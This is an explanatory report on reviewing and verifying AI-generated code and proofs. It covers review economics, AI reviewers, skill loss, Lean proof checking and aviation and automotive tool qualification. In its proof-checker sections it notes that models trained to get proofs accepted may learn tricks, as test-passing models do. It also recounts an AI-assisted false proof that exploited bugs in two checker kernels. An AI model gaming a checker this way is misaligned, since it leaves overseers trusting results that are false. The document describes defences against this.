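| Cost of review (C) | $15 | $270 | $30 |
| Expected benefit (p × d × L) | $60 | $175 | $50 |
| Benefit minus cost | $45 | −$95 | $20 |

The large change is seven times as likely to contain a defect, but reviewing it in one piece loses money because the reviewer takes three hours and catches fewer defects. The ten smaller reviews take longer in total and cost $300, but their expected benefit is about $500. The 4.2 percent chance of a defect in each part assumes that all ten parts are equally likely to be faulty, independently of one another, so the chance that none is faulty is 0.958^10, or about 0.65. Splitting the change would make it harder to find faults that arise from the way the parts work together.

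The experiments support the direction of these assumptions, though not the particular numbers. Singh and colleagues found that people accept more wrong revisions in complex code, so d falls with complexity. Khojah and colleagues found that the label adds the most time to complex passages, so C rises with it. However, a long change is not always complex, and one that renames a variable everywhere may be easy to review.

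When a review would cost more than it gains, the team can merge the change unread, reject it, or ask for smaller parts. Merging the large change unread carries an average loss of 0.35 × $2,000, or $700, so the team should choose one of the other two options if the change is worth less than that to them.

The rule also leaves out two effects of review. Reviewers sometimes reject sound code, which adds to the cost. They also improve code that already works, so a team that counts only the defects it catches will undervalue review. Khojah and colleagues cite research by Beller and colleagues in which only about 15 percent of the changes that resulted from code review altered what the program did. Most of the others improved its structure or documentation.

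People may also apply the rule with the wrong numbers. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that reviewers miss defects mainly because they do not realise how likely a change is to contain one. A reviewer who thinks p is 0.005 when it is 0.05 will estimate the expected benefit at $6 instead of $60, and may approve the function after a glance.

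Knowledge of the model matters to this decision only if it changes one of the terms. An engineer who knows that a model often mishandles negative numbers can raise her estimate of p for functions that process refunds. She can also check those functions first, which raises d or lowers C. If telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code raised d from 0.446 to 0.577, as it did in Tang and colleagues' study, the information would be worth about $13 for each short function in the example. If it only made them read more slowly, it would raise C with no benefit. Knowing how a language model computes its output would also have to improve the estimate of p, raise d or lower C to be useful here, and these experiments did not test whether it does.

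### Whether reviewers can keep up

When a team has more changes worth reviewing than hours to review them, it makes sense to start with those that bring the most benefit per hour. In the example, an hour spent reviewing short functions brings $360 in expected benefit, compared with $58 for the undivided large change. Programmers already ration their attention when a tool offers them code. *An Eye for AI* reports that 35 professional and student developers did not look at about half of the suggestions an AI tool displayed while they worked. Ignoring suggestions does no harm if they never enter the program, but someone has to deal with a pull request.

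Generated code also shifts work to maintainers, because a contributor can produce a change in minutes and leave a maintainer to work out what it is for and whether it is safe. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026), which reports further answers from the 239 practitioners, calls the work the contributor skipped "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can be hard to review if it comes without a reason, evidence of testing or a person responsible for it. An author can make an incomplete change easy to review by saying plainly what it leaves undone. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and a person had tested it, could answer questions and would look after it once merged.

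Rahman and colleagues also collect evidence from code repositories. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and estimated that the arrival of AI-generated contributions had reduced the merge rate for one-time contributors by about 18 percent. Some of those contributors will have written their code themselves, so newcomers may be getting less of their work merged because of a shortage of reviewer attention that they did not cause.

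*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) tries to explain how this shortage affects quality. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had a language model label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used these labels to build a theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In the theory, AI increases the amount of code, which gives reviewers more work. They then read less closely, and they also grow more tired and care less about doing the work well. Tidy, conventional-looking code makes them even less careful. Scepticism towards AI makes them read more closely but more slowly.

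The theory describes what practitioners believe and is meant as a set of claims for others to test. Software companies and enthusiastic early users write much of the practitioner writing of this kind, and AI may have written some of it. The result from Singh and colleagues is consistent with the theory's claim that harder reviews catch less, but they varied the complexity of the code rather than the reviewers' workload.

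Data from GitHub are more encouraging, at least about how many changes get reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, much the same as for human-written changes. The early willingness to merge agents' work without human review seems to have been temporary in these projects.

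It is less clear how independent those reviews were. For 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues show that agent-written changes get either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. There is a case for counting her, since she did not write the code and can read it without an author's attachment. But if she forgot a requirement, such as handling refunds, when she wrote the prompt, she may forget it again when she reads the result.

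Agarwal and colleagues also cite another team's study, in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes are now reviewed but each review is more superficial, which a count of reviews would not show.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot inspect everything AI agents produce and should stop trying. It proposes that developers instead examine selected evidence, such as the agent's assumptions, the points where it was uncertain and the links between each requirement and the code that meets it. It also calls for review to continue after release, with AI agents monitoring the code.

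This would lower C, but its effect on d depends on where the evidence comes from. If an agent summarizes its own reasoning, reviewers may catch fewer errors, as the CSIRO participants did when they read a model's explanation instead of the source. The results of last month's refunds would be better evidence, because they do not depend on the agent's account. Monitoring after release works best for faults that are easy to undo.

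### AI reviewers

Another way to ease the shortage is to have AI review the code. This costs little per change, so by the rule it can be worth doing even if it catches only a modest share of defects. The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed disagree about the size of that share. One source reports that the AI review tool CodeRabbit caught about 82 percent of planted bugs, with a false positive rate of 15 percent. Others complain that such tools flag style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy use, or that they report security holes in safe database queries.

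Even with the favourable figures, people would have many warnings to check. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that the tool catches 41 of them but wrongly flags 15 percent of the sound changes. Reviewers would have to check 41 correct warnings and about 143 false ones, and after dismissing several false warnings in a row, they may dismiss a correct one. Planted bugs may also be easier to detect than the mistakes that models make.

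A good AI reviewer lowers the value of the human review that follows it. If it removes 60 percent of the faulty short functions in the earlier example, p falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. The remaining defects are likely to be harder to catch. If a person finds only 30 percent of them, the expected benefit of human review is 0.02 × 0.3 × $2,000, or $12, less than its $15 cost. A team could reasonably stop reading functions of this kind if it has measured the AI reviewer's performance on its own code. If the tool catches only 20 percent of the faulty functions, the team would be giving up a review worth more than it costs.

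AI reviewers may also lack an experienced professional's judgement. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and holds the models to the standard it expects of people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, including the successors of those two.

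Those results do not measure code review, where running the program can settle many disagreements. They are most relevant to questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether code is clear or belongs in a different part of the program. An AI reviewer may approve code that a maintainer would reject on those grounds. As with AI-written tests, the reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

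Human review also spreads knowledge through a team. A senior engineer's comment on one pull request can change how a junior colleague writes the next 20. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say that AI reviewers rarely leave comments like this, and that people don't feel responsible for a change nobody has read closely.

### Whether relying on generated code erodes the skill to review it

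The value of d depends on the reviewer's skill, which engineers have traditionally acquired by writing and repairing code. If models do that work, reviewers may gradually get worse at checking it. Reviews that look adequate today could then be relying on skills that the team is no longer replacing.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested part of this objection. It recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could fully solve both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

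The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on those about reading code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. The assistant did not make people reliably faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

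How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
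| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able developers may have asked better questions. The experiment measured how much people learned about an unfamiliar library in about an hour, not whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. But users do even less themselves with a coding agent than with a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with agents.

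Two other studies also suggest that the effect of AI depends on how people use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, then without help again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. This may be because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and compared their practice records with the entry lists of supervised contests that forbid AI. The results suggest that people who use AI still qualify for these contests unless they use it in place of their own practice. The researchers had to infer AI use from evidence such as unusually few failed attempts, which can also be a sign of talent.

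*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an earlier experiment, found no loss of skill among beginners who could use OpenAI's Codex. They made more progress on code-writing tasks than beginners without it, with fewer errors. They then did as well as the other group at modifying code by hand and on a test without AI. A week later they scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The training may explain why the result differs from Shen and Tamkin's. The beginners had to modify code themselves after each writing task, so even those who had generated all their code got some practice, whereas Shen and Tamkin's participants could paste in the assistant's solution and move on.

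## Machine-checked proof of generated code and mathematics

Reviewing code by hand takes skill, time and attention. A short program can check some answers instead, and the check is just as good whether the answer came from an expert, a language model or a guess.

Suppose 40 friends want to travel in two buses, but some pairs have quarrelled and refuse to share one. A program reads the list of quarrels and reports that no seating works. Checking this by trying every seating would take about 550 billion attempts (2^39). But the program can also return a ring of quarrels as proof: Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ana. If Ana takes the first bus, Ben has to take the second, Carla the first, Dev the second and Eve the first, where Ana already is. No ring with an odd number of people can be split between two buses, so a checker only has to confirm that each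 quarrel is on the original list, that the ring closes and that the number of people in it is odd.

If a seating does exist, the program returns it, and the checker looks for quarrelling pairs on the same bus. Computer scientists call the ring or the seating a certificate, and a program that supplies one with every answer a certifying algorithm. A faulty program may fail to produce a valid certificate, which leaves the user without an answer, but a correct checker will reject any wrong answer. The user still has to trust the checker, the list of quarrels and the argument about odd rings.

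A certificate proves only what its checker tests. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms a claimed factorization of 8,051, but it doesn't show that 83 and 97 are prime.

### How a proof checker works

For a claim such as "this function is correct for every input", the certificate is a formal proof, in which each step applies one of a fixed set of rules. For example, a step might take "n is even" and "if n is even, then n + 2 is even" and conclude that n + 2 is even. A proof checker confirms that the first statement matches the condition in the second, then moves on to the next step.

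Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, describe its design as a small trusted core, or kernel, that checks untrusted proofs, and consider this a natural fit for AI. The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a model found it by guessing, by searching or by copying a pattern from its training text.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs, rather than with honest attempts that may contain mistakes. This is sensible even if no model intends to deceive anyone, because a model trained to get proofs accepted may learn tricks, as models trained to pass tests do.

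For such proofs, the documentation recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where it can't interfere with the rest of the computer. It then checks the proof with Lean's core outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the user's statement. The user still has to trust several things.

| What the user still trusts | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
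| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement | It differs from what the user meant | Someone who knows the subject reads it and the definitions it uses |
| The axioms | The author assumes the theorem or leaves a gap | A command lists every axiom behind the proof |
| The logic | Its rules allow a contradiction | Logicians compare it with standard set theory |
| The core | A bug lets an invalid step through | An independently written core checks the proof too |
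| The checking tool and sandbox | The submitted code tampers with the check | The user keeps them up to date |
| The hardware | The computer makes an error | Someone repeats the check on another machine |

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean has three standard axioms, and the Lean Language Reference advises users to check that a proof relies on no others. An author can "prove" a theorem in one line by declaring it as an axiom, or can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms reveals both.

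Lean's logic is probably a user's smallest concern. Earlier work showed that it is free of contradictions exactly if standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who trusts that version of set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

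### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The core is itself a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted because it exploited a bug in the core. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

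In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes a postmortem according to which Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug affected even the recommended tool until then.

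A second core did not help in this case. Nanoda, an independently written checker, lacked that bug but had another. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs, so it passed both checks. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found bugs of this kind in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

Honest authors are unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, since exploiting it took deliberately misleading code. A model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find one, so a second checker is worth running even though it accepted this proof. Researchers can also verify the checkers themselves. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) wrote a complete checker in Lean that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one, and proved parts of the core correct.

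For honest proofs, the statement is more often the weak point. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* audited the 26 Lean files that its pages described as machine-checked. Six different cores accepted all 26, but 13 of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved. No core could have detected this, because the descriptions are not part of a core's input. This evidence comes from one personal site, whose owner has since corrected the descriptions.

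### Proving that a program meets its specification

Engineers have long been able to prove programs correct, but the work was too much for most projects. The verified operating-system core seL4 took about ten times as long to prove as to design and implement, and needed more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that language models could change this, because once the statement being proved is right, the contents of the proof hardly matter. Generated proofs therefore need less careful review than generated code. Langley notes that the contents still matter when engineers have to repair a proof after the code changes, or when a proof is complicated enough to exhaust the checker's memory.

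Models have improved quickly at this work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny is a language designed for verification, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both pass much of the proving to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to supply more of the steps. The three sets of tasks also differed, so these results can't be used to rank the languages.

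Those rates date from September 2025 and almost certainly understate what current models can do. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that by March 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs had converted the C compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura adds that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. A single library doesn't establish a success rate, but zlib is a far larger program than a benchmark exercise.

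"Correct" here means correct according to a specification. A specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers might have one requirement:

in sort(xs), no number is larger than the one after it

The following program meets it for every list:

sort(xs) = []

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output contain no pair of numbers in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is short and valid. The specification must also require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the output have the same length would let the program return a list of zeros, and requiring only that every number in the output come from the input would let it turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. With the full condition, each list of whole numbers has only one correct output, but the specification still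 permits a program that tries every ordering and takes centuries to sort 30 numbers.

For the bill-splitting function, the engineer could require one share per person, shares that add up to the original amount, and no two shares more than a cent apart. If she requires this for every amount, nobody can prove the Java function correct, because three refunds of 33 cents don't add up to 100 cents. The failed attempt would lead her to the defect. If she requires it only for amounts of zero or more, the proof will succeed and customers will still get the wrong refunds.

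She could also prove the right statement about a program other than the one in use. Suppose a model translates the function into Lean to verify it. Lean's usual whole-number division, unlike Java's, rounds so that the remainder is never negative. In Lean, dividing −100 by 3 gives −34 with a remainder of 2. The loop then hands out two cents, and the shares come to −33, −33 and −34, which is correct. Lean would accept a proof that the translation always works, while the Java version that handles customers' money would still lose a cent.

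### Whether specifications match what people want

No checker can compare a specification with an intention that nobody has written down. If the model writes both the specification and the code, it may leave the same case out of both, just as it may with code and tests. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean and asked separately for code, specifications and proofs. The best general-purpose model wrote a specification that accepted all the right results and rejected the wrong ones for only about half of the tasks, and a successful proof for fewer than one in 20. Proofs have improved greatly since then, and specifications may have too, but the checker still cannot detect a wrong specification.

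People can test a specification much as they test code, by giving it examples whose correct outcome they know. For the sorting function, the engineer could supply the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty list as the output. If the specification accepts this pair, it is missing a requirement. The experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements used the same approach. Such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks of trying, but an engineer who has to imagine a wrong output may notice an omission that she would overlook when reading a formula.

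Much of an ordinary program also has no obvious specification. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a blogging site, with a server, a database and web pages, entirely in Lean. The developer describes most of the work as plain engineering and concludes that only part of such an app can be correct by construction. The app's official test suites define what it has to do, and the developer also proved a few properties. A team with limited time could divide its work similarly, proving properties of the function that splits customers' money and testing the page that displays the result.

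### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics seems better suited to machine checking, because mathematicians state their theorems precisely before they prove them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

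None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had been translated into Lean, so the withdrawals are not evidence against proof checking. A checker would have rejected the faulty step if somebody had formalized it as written. About 45 percent of all the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The withdrawals also reveal little about how many errors remain in the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, since one day is not long to look for them.

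The Lean code does not always prove a paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem at all. One paper's main theorem is Lech's conjecture in full generality, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, a result the post calls impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so a reader has to look up what was checked.

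Even a short statement can be wrong. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but won't accept a proof of it. This kind of mistake tends to come to light, unlike one that makes a theorem too easy to prove. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the "theorem" would have a one-line proof.

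Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post says its writer has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The post suggests that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is fair evidence against mistakes that would make the classification false, such as a definition that describes the wrong group and leaves the right one off the list. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too loose, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

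Running the check can be hard too. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean and asked the blog's author to look at them. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine. Few people own a computer that can check a proof this large, so it is less reassuring that anyone may check it in principle.

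### When the written proof differs from the checked one

A Lean proof can differ from the ordinary-language proof in a mathematical paper, though readers may assume that the two make the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong.

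Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest Lean version uses five, so it proves a weaker result, and its argument is slightly different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's estimate is false, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct.

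The difference is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who builds on the paper's stronger estimate, because Lean has not checked that estimate. OpenAI's sign error spread to two dependent papers in this way. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want written proofs to go through ordinary peer review even when Lean has confirmed the theorem.

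They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully, especially if the translators can ask its author what an ambiguous sentence means. Their worked examples are a more practical warning.

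### Why mathematicians want more than a correct theorem

Langley can disregard a proof's contents because an engineer needs only the guarantee, but many mathematicians want a proof for its contents. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

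Famous problems served as a measure of progress because solving one usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, and that AI's ideas will never become part of mathematics without people willing to develop them. They also object that hurried announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

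The signatories mean understanding of mathematics, not of the model. The declaration does not address how a language model computes its output. A full account of the model's weights would not help a student understand prime numbers better. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, drew the same distinction in June when he described the goal of research as "human understanding of mathematics", in remarks published by Universiteit Leiden (2026).

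Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, and as a valid proof, have changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what AI produces, as they have done with human work. That is plausible, but it assumes the field will keep the people and time that the medallists fear losing. The mathematicians who wrote the classification proof also had to understand their own parts to write them, so others could ask them for explanations.

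A shortage of people who understand the mathematics would eventually weaken the checks too, because somebody has to decide whether a formal definition is the right one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. This could happen, for example, if nobody reads the definitions in a library, because theorems that use a wrong definition will inherit the mistake and Lean will still accept their proofs.

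## What aviation, medicine, law and open-source projects require

Mathematicians can decide for themselves how much checking a proof needs, but regulators and professional bodies partly decide how much checking aircraft makers, doctors and lawyers must do.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft makers used programs that write code long before language models existed. An autocode generator, for example, turns an engineer's diagram of a control system into source code. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check that software. In the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts both as a way to comply with its rules, though a company may propose another.

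DO-178C sets objectives, such as confirming that the source code meets its requirements. The most demanding apply to level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and the least demanding to level D. A company that wants to count a tool's work towards an objective may first have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is dependable for that purpose. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from an industry group without official force, sets out when this is necessary:

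1. If the company does not use the tool to meet an objective, it does not have to qualify the tool.
2. If it does use the tool that way but verifies the output independently of the tool, it still does not have to qualify it.
3. In all other cases it does.

The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on the software's level and on what a mistake by the tool could do. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

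| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company has cut other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with all other work still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, compared with 14 at TQL-5. The Forum calls TQL-5 "a full black box approach" because the company only has to show that the tool does the job it was bought for, and needs no evidence about its development. At TQL-4 the tool's makers must describe everything it does and give some detail of its architecture. At TQL-1 they must document its development about as thoroughly as that of the aircraft's own software.

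Pothon (2013), a consultant on aviation software, writes in *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation. The committee asked that a tool be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. DO-178C also relies on several layers of checking, so that one layer can catch errors another misses. A company that drops a layer because it trusts a tool therefore needs more evidence about that tool.

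Many tool errors do no harm. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) points out that if a code generator crashes or writes code that the compiler rejects, the result is no software. A wrong comment doesn't change how the aircraft behaves. The dangerous error is code that departs from its requirements in a way that no later step detects, and the qualification rule targets that error.

### Applying the aviation rule to a language model

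Suppose a language model writes a function for an aircraft's level A software that divides a fuel load among the tanks. The function will run in flight as part of that software, so the model could introduce an error into the software.

If the team verifies the code, it doesn't have to qualify the model or know anything about how the model works. The team must confirm that the code does everything in the detailed requirements and nothing else, fits the planned architecture, and cannot run out of time or memory. It must also trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, then test the function against the requirements. If the requirements don't mention that ground crews also remove fuel, which is a negative load, the function could pass all these checks with the same kind of defect as the one that splits refunds. DO-178C leaves the question of whether the requirements are right to an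 earlier stage of the aircraft's design.

If the team skips verification, it has to qualify the model at TQL-1, which nobody could do with current language models. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which is mainly about AI on board aircraft, explains that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design and trace each part back to a requirement. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights in this way, whether the network runs on board or writes code on the ground. So aviation requires companies to know in detail how a code generator is built only if they don't check its output.

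The team could have another program do some of the checking. Pothon describes an arrangement in which an unqualified generator writes the code that will fly, a separately developed generator writes a second version from the same design, and a checker compares the two. The second generator and the checker can't put an error into the code that flies, so together they may need only TQL-5, even for level A software. As with a proof checker, the team has to justify its trust in the programs that test the answer instead of the one that produces it. Pothon offers this as his own view, because the Forum could not agree on a paper about it.

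The two generators must be unlikely to make the same mistake. Pothon would not allow them to share libraries, and doubts that two tools written in the same language are different enough. Two language models trained on much of the same text would have trouble meeting that standard. The comparison also can't establish some properties, such as the code's worst-case running time. An unqualified generator earns less credit than a qualified one, so the team cannot cut back its tests.

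An AI reviewer would in theory be easier to qualify, because a tool that only looks for errors and replaces no other work needs only TQL-5. A company could try to qualify it by running it on code with known faults. If the tool changes, the company must assess the change's effects and verify the tool again, which would be difficult with a hosted model whose supplier updates it without notice.

Aviation treats compilers the same way. The Forum says companies typically don't qualify their compilers, because tests of the finished software also test what the compiler did. This practice gives little support to software engineers who cite compilers as a precedent for running a model's code unread, since an aircraft maker must test the compiled program even when the compiler has a long record.

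### What aviation regulators say about machine learning

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), extended this logic to AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The agency says AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". A company that relies on an output in safety-related work without such a check should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. The paper describes the agency's approach and is not a binding rule.

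The binding rules are not yet in place. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and the agency intends to add generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and it took comments until August 12. An industry standard, ED-324, was due at the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

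Most of this work concerns models that run during a flight, such as one that recognises a runway in a camera image. Nobody can review such a model's output before the aircraft acts on it, so EASA asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the model's robustness. It also wants users to have explanations suited to the situation, and warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

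The FAA's roadmap avoids discussing trust in AI. It treats AI as a tool that can't be responsible for anything, and holds companies responsible for their products and evidence of compliance, however they produced them. An aircraft maker therefore couldn't defend a bad test report by saying that a model wrote it.

### Confidence in software tools for cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, also starts from harm and detection, but it grades detection. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, a team first asks whether a malfunction in the tool could affect safety. If it could, the team rates its confidence that something in its process would prevent or detect the resulting error.

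| Could a malfunction affect safety? | Confidence that the team would prevent or detect the error | Tool confidence level | Must the team qualify the tool? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Any | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Yes |

The classification depends on how a team uses a tool as well as on the tool itself, as Siemens emphasises in a blog post on the standard. A model that writes braking code is at TCL1 if the team can show that its reviews and tests would very probably catch a mistake, but at TCL3 if the team merges the code unread. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* generally puts the company's own testing tool, Reactis, at TCL3, because in most uses at least one of its possible errors could escape detection.

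This is a better question than whether somebody checked the output, because a review can leave many bugs in place, as it did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. But the definitions don't specify a number for "high", so a team that has never measured its reviews can still give itself a good rating.

A team that has to qualify a tool can test it, assess how its makers developed it or point to successful earlier use. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the standard as treating the tool as a black box, and reports that its team qualified a verification tool by running it on test cases. None of these methods requires explaining why the tool gave a particular answer. Testing a language model raises the generality problem again.

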